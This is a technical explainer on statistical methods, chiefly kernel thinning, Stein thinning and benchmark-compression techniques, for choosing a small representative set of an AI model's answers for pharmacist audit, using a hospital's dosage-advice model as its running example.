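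$$\mathrm{KSD}^2=\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}k_p(x_i,x_j)$$

This is the squared *kernel Stein discrepancy*, which measures how far the subset is from the target without using draws from the target.

Stein thinning builds the subset one item at a time. At each step it adds the pool item *x* with the lowest value of

$$k_p(x,x)+2\sum_{j\ \text{already chosen}}k_p(x_j,x)$$

As an example, let the target be the standard normal distribution, so *s*(*x*) = −*x*, and let the ordinary kernel be 1/√(1 + (*x* − *y*)²). The first term of the rule is then 1 + *x*². Suppose a chain started far away at 10 and later visited 0, 1 and −1.

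| Candidate | Score for first pick | Score after choosing 0 | Score after choosing 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 1.94 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.94 | 4.94 |
| −1 | 2 | 0.94 | −0.92 |
| 10 | 101 | 100.8 | 102.8 |

The method picks 0, then 1 (tied with −1), then −1. It never comes close to picking 10, although its input doesn't mark which draws belonged to the burn-in. It chooses the same item again when a repeat would represent the target better than any new item.

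*Probabilistic Inference and Learning with Stein's Method* (2026) notes that keeping a running total for each candidate makes the amount of computation proportional to the pool size times the subset size. For the hospital, that would be a million kernel evaluations, compared with about a hundred million for kernel thinning. *Optimizing Kernel Discrepancies via Subset Selection* (2025) suggests that directly optimising the Stein discrepancy of the whole subset could be an alternative to the greedy rule.

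Riabiz and colleagues prove that the subset satisfies

$$\mathrm{KSD}^2\le \mathrm{KSD}^2_{\text{best}}+\frac{1+\log m}{m}\max_i k_p(x_i,x_i)$$

where the first term on the right is the lowest squared discrepancy that any non-negative weighting of the entire pool can achieve. As with the MMD, the KSD multiplied by a function's norm limits the error in its average. The norm here is the one in the Stein kernel's space, after subtracting the function's mean.

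This bound does not show an advantage over random sampling. In the normal example, 100 independent draws from the target have a typical KSD of √(2/100) = 0.14. The largest of 10,000 normal draws lies about 4 from the centre, so the maximum in the bound is about 17 and the bound on the KSD is close to 1. Stein thinning has done better than this bound in experiments, but its main advantage is that it can use a pool drawn from the wrong distribution.

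### Correcting a biased pool

Riabiz and colleagues show that the selected subset converges to the target even when the chain follows a different distribution, provided that the tails meet certain conditions and the chain can reach every region where the target has any probability. The chain must reach all these regions because Stein thinning selects only from existing draws, although it can leave out surplus ones.

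The researchers needed this property for the heart model because chains aimed at the true target gave non-overlapping results when started from different random seeds. They therefore ran a chain on a flattened version of the target, which is easier to explore, and used Stein thinning to select draws that matched the original. The results then agreed across seeds. Support points, which match the pool of draws, reproduced the flattened version.

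*Debiased Distribution Compression* (Li, Dwivedi and Mackey, 2024) combines this correction with kernel thinning. Its method, Stein Kernel Thinning, first makes many picks by Stein thinning, which can repeat good draws and skip bad ones, and then halves the set of picks repeatedly. To get 100 items from 10,000, it would make 12,800 picks and halve them seven times. Under conditions on the kernel and the tails, the extra error compared with the best weighting of the pool shrinks roughly as 1/*m*, while plain Stein thinning is only guaranteed a rate of 1/√*m*. On the enzyme model, the paper's methods used one chain and matched a procedure that needed six chains to locate the burn-in.

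Li and colleagues' methods can be used without knowing which distribution produced the pool. The textbook correction requires that knowledge because it multiplies each draw by an importance weight, the ratio of its probability under the target to its probability under the distribution that produced it. Li and colleagues also offer versions that assign their own weights to the selected items and need far fewer items. An auditor should prefer the version with non-negative weights, because the other allows negative weights, which could produce a failure rate below zero.

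### Wrong proportions

Stein thinning can badly misrepresent the proportions of a target with separate clusters. Bénard, Staber and Da Veiga (2023), in *Kernel Stein Discrepancy thinning*, drew 3,000 points from a mixture with 20% of its probability in one cluster and 80% in another, and used the method to choose 300 of them. On average, 53% of the chosen points came from the smaller cluster.

The gradient of the log density causes this. Deep inside a cluster, the density is almost exactly the cluster's share multiplied by the cluster's own shape. Taking the logarithm turns the share into an added constant, whose gradient is zero. Bénard and colleagues prove that when two distant clusters fit the target about equally well, the discrepancy is lowest when the sample is split almost evenly between them, whatever their true shares are. *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (2024) recommends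 the discrepancy as a guide to sample quality, except when the target has distant high-probability regions.

This could badly bias an audit's estimate of the failure rate. If the audit set were split evenly between the hospital's dosage questions (32% failures) and the rest (2%), its expected failure rate would be 17%, whereas a random sample's would be 8%, the true rate.

The method also tends to pick points in the low-density valley between clusters. The term *k*ₚ(*x*, *x*) is small wherever the density is flat, which includes the bottom of a valley as well as the top of a peak. A small set of points from the valley can therefore have a lower discrepancy than a sample from the target.

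Bénard and colleagues correct both faults by changing the selection rule. At step *t*, their regularised version minimises

$$k_p(x,x)+\Delta^+\log p(x)-\lambda t\log p(x)+2\sum_{j\ \text{already chosen}}k_p(x_j,x)$$

The Δ⁺ term adds up the positive second derivatives of the log density, which penalises valleys. The *λ* term rewards items with a high density, which restores some of the missing information about the clusters' shares. In the same 20/80 example, the regularised method took 11% of its points from the smaller cluster. That is closer to the true 20% than 53% is, but with the hospital's failure rates the method would still estimate a true 8% as about 5%. There is no reliable way to tune *λ* in a real application, since the true shares are unknown. Bénard and colleagues use 1/*m* by default.

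### Edits in place of gradients

None of this applies directly to text. A gradient describes how the density responds to tiny changes, but text changes in discrete steps, such as from "5 mg" to "50 mg". Embeddings can change by small amounts, but the model assigns probabilities to texts, not to points in embedding space. Finding the density of its outputs there would require adding up the probabilities of all the texts whose embeddings are near each point. The hospital could fit a density to the embeddings of its pool, but then it would be matching the pool again, with an extra approximation.

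Baum, Kanagawa and Gretton (2023), in *A Kernel Stein Test of Goodness of Fit for Sequential Models*, replace the gradient with comparisons between a text and its edited neighbours. An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. For any function *f* of a text, they define

$$(\mathcal A f)(x)=\sum_{y\ \text{one edit from}\ x} \frac{p(y)}{p(x)+p(y)}\,\bigl(f(y)-f(x)\bigr)$$

Its average under the model is zero. When we multiply each term by *p*(*x*), the factor in front becomes *p*(*x*)*p*(*y*)/(*p*(*x*) + *p*(*y*)). Swapping *x* and *y* leaves this factor unchanged but reverses the sign of *f*(*y*) − *f*(*x*), so the contributions from editing *x* into *y* and *y* into *x* cancel. Applying this operation to both arguments of a text kernel gives a Stein kernel for texts of any length. The Stein kernel depends only on ratios of probabilities, so it would also work for a power distribution.

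Baum and colleagues built the discrepancy to test whether a sample came from a given model. In one experiment, they used GPT-2 to complete questions beginning "How are" and checked whether the test could detect that some of the 50 sampled completions came from the prompt "Where is" instead. It detected this more often than a test based on the MMD. The completions were at most five tokens long and came from a small, old model, so they are very different from a paragraph of medical advice. In another experiment, they changed only the lengths of the sequences, from an average of 8 symbols to as many as 20, and the test failed to detect the change.

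In principle, Baum and colleagues' kernel could go straight into the greedy selection rule, because Riabiz and colleagues' bound holds for any kernel whose average under the target is zero. The practical obstacle is the amount of computation, since the hospital would need the model's probability for every answer and every edited neighbour. A 300-token answer with 16 alternatives considered at each position has 4,800 neighbours, which comes to 48 million texts to score across the pool. Editing only the last token would take much less computation, but it gave a relatively weak test in Baum and colleagues' experiments.

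Another problem, which more computing can't solve, is that the model gives the probability of an answer *given a question*, but not how often patients ask each question. If the edits change only the answers, they can never turn a dosage question into one about side effects, so the discrepancy doesn't constrain the mix of questions. The hospital would have to set that mix separately, for instance by choosing the right number of questions on each topic.

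### Scoring an old pool with a new version

Suppose the hospital replaces its model but keeps the 10,000 answers from the old version. The new version can compute a log-probability for each old answer, and the hospital might want to use these numbers to pick 100 answers that represent the new version's behaviour.

Choosing the answers with the highest log-probabilities would bias the sample towards short, predictable answers, which the new version may well get right more often than the rest. Importance weights, which also use the old version's log-probabilities, would correct for this in theory, but the ratio between the two versions' probabilities compounds with every token. If two 300-token answers differ in their average log-ratio by 0.02 per token, their weights differ by a factor of *e*⁶, or about 400, so a few answers would dominate the estimate.

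The edit-based Stein discrepancy doesn't need the old version's probabilities, but it has the drawbacks and blind spots described above. The pool also contains only one answer to each question, so selecting for typical answers would mean selecting some questions over others, which would change the mix of questions.

A pool of 10,000 answers from the old version may also lack examples of errors that the new version makes. This can happen even though a model sampled at normal temperature gives every possible text some probability, so that the old version technically covers the new one. Suppose the new version makes a dosing error in one answer in a hundred, and the old version made it in one in a million. The old pool then almost certainly contains no example of the error, and no selection rule can put one in the audit set.

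A much simpler option is for the hospital to give the new version the same 10,000 questions. The answers would be independent draws from the right distribution, so kernel thinning could select from them directly, without gradients, edits or weights. Generating them should cost little compared with paying pharmacists to review them. The old pool's only remaining advantage is that pharmacists may already have judged some of its answers.

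## Choosing a kernel that tracks the expert's verdict

Kernel thinning matches the averages the kernel describes, even if they are unrelated to the pharmacists' verdicts. An audit set can therefore match the pool closely on topic, length and tone but estimate the failure rate no better than a random sample.

### The error bound and the verdict's norm

As noted earlier, when the verdict *v* belongs to the kernel's function space, the error in the failure rate is at most its norm times the MMD:

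$$\left|\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m v(y_j)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n v(x_i)\right|\;\le\;\|v\|\times \mathrm{MMD}$$

where the *y*ⱼ are the audit set and the *x*ᵢ are the pool. Kanagawa, Sriperumbudur and Fukumizu (2016), in *Convergence guarantees for kernel-based quadrature rules in misspecified settings*, derive this in two steps. The average of *v* over a set of items is the inner product of *v* with the set's average feature list, so the error is the inner product of *v* with the difference between the audit set's list and the pool's. An inner product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, and the length of that difference is the MMD.

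With an MMD of 0.03, the error is at most 3 percentage points for a verdict of norm 1 and at most 15 points for a verdict of norm 5, which is no help when the failure rate is 8%.

A yes-or-no verdict may have no norm in the kernel's function space, in which case the bound doesn't apply. Steinwart (2020), in *Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces Cannot Contain all Continuous Functions*, notes that the function space of a continuous kernel contains only continuous functions, so it excludes a verdict that jumps from 0 to 1 as the embedding changes smoothly. The audit may still be accurate without the bound. For example, the Gaussian kernel's space excludes even constant functions, according to *A Kernel-Based Approach for Modelling Gaussian Processes with Functional Information* (2022), but a constant verdict such as "every answer passes" has the same average on any subset, so every audit set gets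 it exactly right.

The norm is finite because the hospital only needs the verdict at its 10,000 pool items. With a Gaussian kernel and distinct embeddings, some function in the space matches the verdict at every item. The smallest norm of any such function is √(**v**ᵀ*K*⁻¹**v**), where **v** is the list of verdicts and *K* is the table of similarities. This norm can still be very large. Suppose each of the 800 failures has an acceptable near-duplicate with a similarity of 0.98, and each of these pairs is unlike everything else in the pool. The norm is then 142, and even with an MMD of 0.03 the bound allows an error of 426 percentage points.

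*Convergence Analysis of Deterministic Kernel-Based Quadrature Rules in Misspecified Settings* (Kanagawa and colleagues, 2017) proves that kernel-matched averages can still converge, though more slowly, when a function such as the expert's verdict is rougher than the kernel is suited to. Under the paper's conditions, an error that would shrink as *n*^(−*b*) shrinks as *n*^(−*θb*) instead, where *θ* is between 0 and 1 and gets smaller as the function gets rougher. The paper also notes that a narrower function space gives faster rates but is more likely to leave out the function of interest.

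Dwivedi and Mackey's "Generalized Kernel Thinning" gives a way to guard against a kernel that suits the expert's verdict poorly. They rescale the kernel to a maximum of 1 and then add 1 to each item's similarity to itself. This gives every item a feature no other item shares, so any bounded verdict on the pool has a modest norm. When the pool is split with this kernel, the error shrinks at nearly random sampling's rate for any bounded verdict, and at the faster rate for verdicts that suit the original kernel. The constants are too large for the guarantee to be much use at 100 reviews, but the change takes only one line of code.

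### Two answers that differ by one digit

Suppose the pool contains two answers about paracetamol that are identical except for the maximum dose. One gives the usual adult limit of 4 g in 24 hours, and the other gives 8 g. A pharmacist would pass the first and fail the second, but an embedding will probably place them very close together.

Embedding models are bad at numbers. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, gave 13 models questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" with two candidate answers that differed only in the number, here 20% and 5%. The models placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. With four-digit whole numbers, they did no better than guessing. The best result was 74%, for one model on numbers like 0.8.

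Negation causes a similar problem. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) reports cosine similarities of 0.80, 0.87 and 0.96 between "Evidence of tumour" and "No evidence of tumour" under three embedding models. For "Renal cell carcinoma" and its abbreviation "RCC", the same models produced similarities of only 0.06, 0.25 and 0.74. With all three models, the pair with opposite meanings therefore scored as more similar than the pair with the same meaning.

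If the kernel is cosine similarity and the two paracetamol answers score 0.96, any function that gives one a 0 and the other a 1 has a norm of at least about 3.6. Kernel thinning will also treat the answers as interchangeable, so the failing answer has roughly an even chance of ending up in the audit set.

### How much of the verdict the features explain

The norm is hard to estimate and the bound is loose, so an auditor needs a more practical measure. Write the verdict as a linear prediction from the kernel's features plus a remainder:

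$$v(x)=\alpha+\beta^\top\phi(x)+e(x)$$

Here *φ*(*x*) is the item's feature list, and least squares over the pool gives *α* and *β*. The share of the verdict's variance that the prediction accounts for is *R*². If the audit set matches the pool's average on every feature, the prediction contributes no error and only the remainder is left. As long as the selection treats the remainder as a random draw would, the standard error becomes

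$$\sqrt{\frac{(1-R^2)\,p(1-p)}{m}}$$

*Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for benchmark questions. Its features are the scores of a few probe models, which are models already scored on the pool, and it uses them to predict each question's difficulty averaged over many models. One pharmacist's verdict on one answer is noisier than such an average, so the hospital should expect a lower *R*² than a benchmark designer would.

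At an *R*² of 0.3, the error of the 100-review audit falls from 2.7 to 2.3 percentage points, which is the error expected from 143 random reviews. At an *R*² of 0.5, the error matches that of 200 random reviews. Halving the original 2.7-point error requires an *R*² of 0.75.

Even an *R*² of 0.3 is hard to reach for a yes-or-no verdict. Sorting the hospital's questions into dosage questions and all others gives an *R*² of 0.20, even though the two groups' failure rates differ sixteenfold. For an automatic check that flags 8% of the answers to reach 0.3, 58% of the answers it flags would have to be failures, and fewer than 4% of those it passes could be.

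Disagreement between experts limits how well any set of features can predict their verdicts. If two pharmacists' verdicts on the same answers have a correlation of 0.6, and their mistakes are independent, features can explain at most 60% of the variance in one pharmacist's verdicts.

Matching is also imperfect in practice. In the earlier example, the thinned set had an MMD of 0.03 and a typical random set had 0.083, so about 13% of the squared mismatch remained. If the predictable part of the verdict improves by the same proportion, matching with an *R*² of 0.3 removes 26% of the variance instead of 30%, and the error is still about 2.3 points. At this level, improving the features would help much more than improving the balance.

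### What to feed the kernel

A kernel for texts usually starts from a list of numbers for each item. The hospital can get that list from at least six sources.

| Basis for similarity | Cost for the pool | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt text | One embedding per question, reusable for later model versions | Any difference between a good and a bad answer to the same question |
| Output text | One embedding per answer | Changed digits, negations and other small edits |
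| Reasoning traces | One generated trace and one embedding per question | Errors in the final answer that the trace doesn't reflect |
| Hidden states | One pass through a model whose internals the auditor can read | Distinctions that the model represents only weakly |
| Probe model scores | Several other models' answers to the questions, with scores | Errors peculiar to the audited model |
| Automated judge's score | At least one model call per answer | Errors that the judge also overlooks |

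Embedding *reasoning traces* along with the questions is an attempt to capture more than surface wording. *CoT-Core* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) has a model work through each benchmark question step by step, and embeds the question together with the working. It then groups the embeddings into as many clusters as the number of items wanted, and keeps the item nearest the centre of each cluster. Two physics questions, one about a bubble chamber and one about a spherical detector, required the same time dilation calculation, and including the working reduced the cosine distance between them from 0.55 to 0.21. Two questions about the same kind of spotted star needed different physics, and the distance between them rose from 0.20 to 0.39.

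The table shows the average error in a model's estimated benchmark score, in percentage points, when the subset contained 10% of the questions.

| Benchmark | Random sampling | Question embeddings | Question and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version) | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 8.0 | 8.6 | 7.3 |

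Question embeddings did worse than random sampling on three of the four benchmarks. Embeddings that also included the reasoning beat random sampling on all four, but with 15% of the questions, random sampling was slightly better on every benchmark except GPQA.

A small, inexpensive model can produce useful traces. On MMLU-Pro, traces from a 1-billion-parameter model worked about as well as those from a 72-billion-parameter model at two of three subset sizes. Pan and colleagues attribute part of this to the larger model's conversational filler, which makes unrelated items look alike. Removing filler and dead ends lowered the GPQA error from 7.3 to 6.7 points at the 10% size, but condensing each trace to an abstract outline raised it to 8.3. Their traces describe what a question requires, and they keep even the traces that reach a wrong answer. To predict a particular model's failures, the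 hospital should probably embed that model's own reasoning instead, if that reasoning is available.

*Hidden states* are the numbers inside a model as it processes a text. They can contain a distinction but give it little weight. Balogh (2026), in *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders*, studies sparse autoencoders, which re-express hidden states as a list of features that are mostly zero. Changing "3 doses" to "8 doses" can leave that list almost unchanged. A program could read the digit from the text instead, but Balogh points out that no single word carries distinctions such as severity or the side of the body. Adding a training penalty for uneven responses strengthened the weakest responses in all three language models tested. Hidden states also change whenever the model does, which causes problems when a new version arrives.

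*Probe model scores* measure how hard a question is and don't depend on wording. Ling and colleagues use five probe models and score each on a preliminary random sample four times the size of the final subset, so 100 reviews would require 2,000 scored answers. Their benchmarks mostly come with answer keys, but the hospital would need a judge to score the probes' answers. The scores may also be of little use if the audited model makes different mistakes from the probes.

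*An automated judge* comes closest to what the hospital wants, since it is meant to predict the verdict itself. It can also check an answer against a reference, which embeddings of the answer alone cannot do. This check matters for small errors. *MedFabric* (2026) contains medical sentences with a single changed word or number that remain fluent and on topic, so a reader can catch the error only by consulting the source passage. Given the right passage, detectors catch changed numbers relatively easily, but flipped negations are the hardest. If the passage is on the wrong subject, detectors can miss all of these errors.

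Some of the differences between automated judges are harmless here. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, analysed three judges on a safety benchmark. Differences in overall strictness accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score, and disagreements about particular items for another 17%. A strict judge that lowers every score by the same amount gives the same *R*² as a lenient one, because matching uses only the differences between items. Disagreements about particular items do reduce *R*², but averaging several judges' scores would help.

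A judge should score each answer once rather than compare answers in pairs. *QureRadEmbed* (Prabhu, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of comparing radiology reports. GREEN, a generative model that compares two reports and explains the clinical errors, took 2,755 seconds per 1,000 pairs, while comparing the reports' embeddings took 8.8 seconds. GREEN agreed better with radiologists, with a rank correlation of 0.445 against 0.336. But a pool of 10,000 answers has about 50 million pairs, and GREEN would take more than four years to compare them all. At the same speed, scoring each answer once would take under eight hours.

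Another option is to train the embedding on the distinctions that matter. Prabhu and colleagues started with a general embedding model that picked the report with the closer lesion size only 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. They trained it on more than a million radiology reports, with examples that differed in one attribute at a time. In synthetic tests, the trained model ordered reports correctly 99.6% of the time on average across ten attributes. Few hospitals have a comparable collection of answers about medicines. An easier alternative is to have a model extract the dose from each answer, divide it by the recommended dose for that drug, and use the ratio as an extra feature.

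The hospital can use more than one basis, because a weighted sum of kernels is also a kernel. *ICLHerd* (Wen and Mou, 2026) selects training data by adding a kernel on hidden states to a kernel on gradients, which describe how each example would change the model's parameters. Models trained on these selections averaged 59.9 over a maths test and a multilingual one, compared with 56.3 using hidden states alone and 56.5 using gradients alone. Selecting training data is a different task from auditing, but the same construction would help with the paracetamol answers. If the text kernel gives them 0.96, and a kernel on the judge's scores gives them 0 because the judge detected the wrong limit, their average is 0.48, which lowers the minimum norm from about 3.6 to about 1.1.

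### Kernel width

Most kernels have a setting for how quickly similarity falls with distance. For embeddings scaled to length 1, Wen and Mou use the von Mises-Fisher kernel, exp(*κ* cos(*x*, *y*)), where cos(*x*, *y*) is the cosine similarity. A larger *κ* makes similarity fall faster. On these embeddings, the kernel is a Gaussian kernel times a constant, with *κ* equal to one over the Gaussian's squared width.

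Matching with a very wide kernel does little more than align the average embedding, and when the kernel is very narrow, as shown earlier, no subset can do much better than a random one. A common starting point is the median heuristic, which sets the Gaussian's width to the median distance between items, so a pair at that distance has a similarity of 0.61.

No kernel width can fix the paracetamol example, because the problem lies in the embedding. With the kernel rescaled so that identical items score 1, narrowing it from *κ* = 10 to *κ* = 50 lowers the similarity of the two answers from 0.67 to 0.14, but two harmless paraphrases with a cosine of 0.9 then score only 0.007. A kernel narrow enough to separate the two doses also assigns almost no similarity to answers that deserve the same verdict.

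The best width also depends on the task. When Wen and Mou varied *κ* around the median heuristic's value, the maths score peaked at 58.8 with ten times that value. The multilingual score peaked at 60.8 with a hundredth of it, and fell to 43.1 with ten times. They also found that the Gaussian and von Mises-Fisher kernels performed nearly the same, and both did much better than plain cosine similarity. An auditor should therefore worry more about width than about which of those two kernels to use.

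### Checking a kernel on a pilot

A first test takes very few hours of expert time. A pharmacist writes or approves a few dozen pairs of answers that differ by a detail that reverses the verdict, such as a changed dose or a dropped "not", and a few dozen pairs of paraphrases that deserve the same verdict. If the kernel gives the first set similarity scores as high as the second, it is unlikely to explain many failures like a wrong dose or a missing "not".

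Estimating *R*² takes real verdicts on randomly chosen answers, ideally left over from an earlier audit. The auditor predicts each verdict from the others, giving more weight to similar answers, and calculates

$$R^2_{\text{pilot}}=1-\frac{\sum_i (v_i-\hat v_i)^2}{\sum_i (v_i-\bar v)^2}$$

where *v̂*ᵢ is the prediction for item *i* made without using its own verdict, and *v̄* is the average verdict. Leaving out the item's own verdict is essential. A narrow kernel can reproduce every verdict it has already been given, and would otherwise appear to have an *R*² of 1.

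A pilot of 100 answers gives only a rough estimate, because it contains about eight failures. If a judge flags eight answers and five of them are failures, using the flag as the only feature gives an *R*² of 0.35. With four correct flags it would be 0.21, and with six it would be 0.53. One answer could therefore make the judge look barely better than sorting by topic, or better than almost anything else the hospital might try. If the auditor compared dozens of kernels and widths on such a pilot, the best score would mostly reflect luck. It's safer to compare two or three that the auditor chose in advance, and to fall back on random sampling if none has an *R*² clearly above zero.

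### Prompts and repeated outputs

A model sampled twice on the same question can give one good answer and one bad one. Let *q* be the probability that the model fails on a given question. The variance of a verdict then splits into two parts:

$$p(1-p)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(q)}_{B,\ \text{between prompts}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{E}[q(1-q)]}_{W,\ \text{between outputs to one prompt}}$$

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these data variance and prediction variance. Features of the prompt can explain only the first part, so their *R*² can't exceed *B*/(*B* + *W*). If half the variance is between outputs for the same prompt, matching prompts perfectly still leaves that half. Features of the output can explain both parts.

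The split also determines how many outputs to review per prompt. With *m* reviews in total and *r* outputs for each randomly chosen prompt, the variance of the estimated failure rate is

$$\frac{1}{m/r}\left(B+\frac{W}{r}\right)=\frac{rB+W}{m}$$

For a fixed number of reviews, this is lowest at *r* = 1. If *B* and *W* are equal in the hospital's pool, reviewing one answer to each of 100 questions gives an error of 2.7 points, while reviewing four answers to each of 25 questions gives 4.3. If only 10% of the variance is between prompts, the error with four answers per question is still 3.1 points. Reviewing several answers to the same question reduces precision unless every question has the same chance of failure.

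Messing found a similar effect on MMLU, where each review is a model call scored against an answer key. With the same number of calls, asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as asking new questions until they ran out and then trying new prompt wordings.

Wang does recommend averaging over repeated outputs, but for comparing two models on the same questions. The questions' difficulty then largely cancels out, and most of the remaining noise comes from the sampling of answers. On a coding benchmark with 164 questions, averaging reduced the standard error of such a comparison from 4 points to between 1 and 2. That benchmark has no other questions, and a program checks each answer almost for free, whereas the hospital has 10,000 questions and pays for every answer a pharmacist reads.

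A second answer to the same question may be quicker to review if the pharmacist has already looked up the drug. If looking up the drug takes *c*₁ minutes per question and reading takes *c*₂ minutes per answer, the best number of answers per question is about √(*c*₁*W*/(*c*₂*B*)), where *W* is the variance within questions and *B* is the variance between them. When the two times are equal, this gives one answer if the variances are also equal, and three if only 10% of the variance is between questions.

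The split varies widely from task to task. For creative tasks, *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 36% of the variance in output quality to prompts and 11% to repeated sampling. For the number of ideas, it attributes 4% to prompts and 34% to repeated sampling. The hospital can estimate its own split by having an automated judge score two answers to each of several hundred questions. The covariance between the two scores estimates *B*, at least for failures as the judge scores them.

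Adding more outputs to the pool would also help little. With *B* and *W* equal, even unlimited answers to the same 10,000 questions would reduce the pool's sampling error only from 0.27 to 0.19 points. If the hospital generates several answers per question, it should include at most one of them in the audit set.

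## Whether matched subsets beat random ones in practice

Nobody appears to have tried kernel thinning on an expert audit. The nearest evidence comes from *benchmark compression*, in which researchers estimate a model's score on a whole test from a small part of it. They can usually mark the answers with an answer key or a program, so they can score every question and measure how far each subset's average is from the average for the whole test. A hospital that can pay for only 100 expert reviews can't measure that error.

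### Keeping the best of 128 random draws

BestRand, the method that Ling and colleagues propose, comes closest to kernel thinning. It starts from the five probe models' scores on a preliminary random sample, so each question has a list of five scores. BestRand then draws 128 random subsets from that sample and keeps the one whose average scores best match the sample's. If *H* is the list of the sample's five averages and *h*ⱼ is the same list for subset *j*, it keeps the subset with the smallest

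$$d_j=\|h_j-H\|^2$$

This is a squared MMD with the linear kernel *k*(*x*, *y*) = *x*·*y*, the inner product of two questions' score lists. Under this kernel, the average similarity within the sample is *H*·*H*, the average within the subset is *h*ⱼ·*h*ⱼ, and the average between the two is *h*ⱼ·*H*. The formula for the MMD then gives

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=H\cdot H-2\,h_j\cdot H+h_j\cdot h_j=\|h_j-H\|^2$$

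A trial of BestRand is therefore a trial of MMD matching, with a very simple kernel and a cruder search than kernel thinning uses.

The crude search, which keeps the best of 128 random draws, is good enough for five features. If the five averages vary independently and by equal amounts, the best draw's squared mismatch is on average about 9% of a typical draw's. With 50 such features, it would still be more than half. Kernel thinning may help more in that case, since it corrects imbalances as it builds the subset instead of relying on a lucky draw.

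The small preliminary sample is a bigger limitation. For 100 reviews it would contain 400 answers, and the averages of 400 random answers vary around the pool's averages with a quarter of the variance of averages from 100. That error would remain even if the 100 reviewed answers matched the sample perfectly. Scoring the hospital's entire pool would remove it, but would take 50,000 probe answers instead of 2,000.

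Ling and colleagues tested BestRand on 70 benchmarks. For each benchmark, they used five models to build the subset and 5 to 20 others to test it. The table shows the average error, in percentage points, in the test models' estimated scores when the subset contained 2% or 20% of the questions.

| Method | Text, 2% | Text, 20% | Multimodal, 2% | Agent tasks, 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 7.37 | 2.11 | 6.89 | 13.32 |
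| BestRand | 6.27 | 1.73 | 6.16 | 11.94 |
| ZipBench | 6.48 | 2.02 | 6.10 | 12.17 |
| TinyBenchmarks | 7.45 | 2.26 | 7.58 | 13.10 |
| Anchor Points | 7.68 | 6.41 | 8.18 | 12.35 |
| SparseEval (neural network) | 12.53 | 11.74 | 13.61 | 12.32 |

BestRand's error is 10% to 18% lower than random sampling's in every column. On the text benchmarks at 2%, random sampling would need about 38% more questions to match that error. A gain of that size would reduce the error of the hospital's 100-review audit from 2.7 percentage points to 2.3.

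A 2% subset contains 281 questions for MMLU but only two of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks, which explains most of the large errors on agent tasks. The hospital's 100 reviews are only 1% of its pool, but the error depends mainly on the number of reviews, so the hospital is in a better position than the 2% columns might suggest.

The clustering methods have a mixed record. Anchor Points groups questions that the five models found easy or hard in the same pattern, and picks one question from the middle of each group. TinyBenchmarks and ZipBench first estimate each question's difficulty and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, then cluster on those estimates. ZipBench narrowly beat BestRand on multimodal tests at 2%, but at 10% it did worse on them than random sampling, with an error of 3.28 points against 2.94. SparseEval trains a predictor to turn the subset's scores into a full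 score. Its error hardly falls as the subset grows, and the error of Anchor Points hardly falls until the subset is very large. Random error would shrink with more questions, so most of the remaining error is probably bias. Five models provide too little data for these methods. With records from hundreds or thousands of models, the best of them match BestRand.

In a test on simulated driving, the benefit of matching depended on which scores were matched. Ling and colleagues kept 35% of the routes in the Bench2Drive benchmark and matched the probe models' success rates. This lowered the error in the estimated success rate from 3.4 points to 2.6, but the error in driving efficiency only fell from 4.0% to 3.8%. When they matched success, efficiency and two other measures, the efficiency error fell to 2.3% and the success-rate error stayed at 2.6 points. If the pharmacists will also grade severity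 or completeness, the hospital should match on features that predict those grades too.

### Why random draws are usually good and occasionally bad

A subset can be easier than the full test just by luck. Because language models tend to get the same questions right and wrong, an easy subset flatters all of them at once. Ling and colleagues call this shared error the common shift. For *M* models and a subset of *k* questions that is a small part of the test, its standard deviation is roughly

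$$s=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt k}\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{M}}$$

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of a model's scores across questions, and *ρ* is the average correlation between two models' scores on the same questions.

Suppose 20 models each get about half the questions right, so *σ* is 0.5, and the subset has 100 questions. The common shift would have a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points if the models' mistakes were unrelated, and 3.3 points if their correlation were 0.4. Testing more models would hardly reduce the 3.3 points, since only the second term under the root gets smaller.

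In this example, the average error across the 20 models is most often about 3.5 points. But about one subset in 20 has a shift common to all the models of more than 6.4 points, and the average error is then at least as large as that shift. Random sampling is "almost enough" in the sense that most draws are fine, but a few are bad for every model. BestRand helps most with the bad draws. Averaged over comparisons with random sampling, ZipBench and TinyBenchmarks, it roughly halved the chance of an error above random sampling's mean or in its worst 30%.

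When the hospital audits one model, the error in the estimated failure rate follows a bell curve, and one random audit in 20 will be off by more than 5.3 points. When it reviews several models on the same 100 questions, their errors also share a common shift, so the estimated failure rates tend to be too high or too low together.

A shift that affects every model equally doesn't change their order, so removing it can't improve a ranking. This fits the results with 20% of the text questions, where the rank correlation between the subset and the full test was 0.942 for BestRand and 0.941 for random sampling. A hospital that only wants to know which of two models is better would gain almost nothing from this kind of matching.

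### Selecting from text alone

Probe scores cost money, so it would be convenient if the text of the questions were enough. Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Coresets Before Score Sets*, tested this on 61,498 prompts from 35 benchmarks, with scores from 18 models. They turned each prompt into an embedding together with its reference answer, test cases or other marking information, and chose between 70 and 200 prompts. Their preferred method, *facility location*, picks the subset *A* that maximises

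$$f(A)=\sum_{i\in\text{pool}}\ \max_{j\in A} w_{ij}$$

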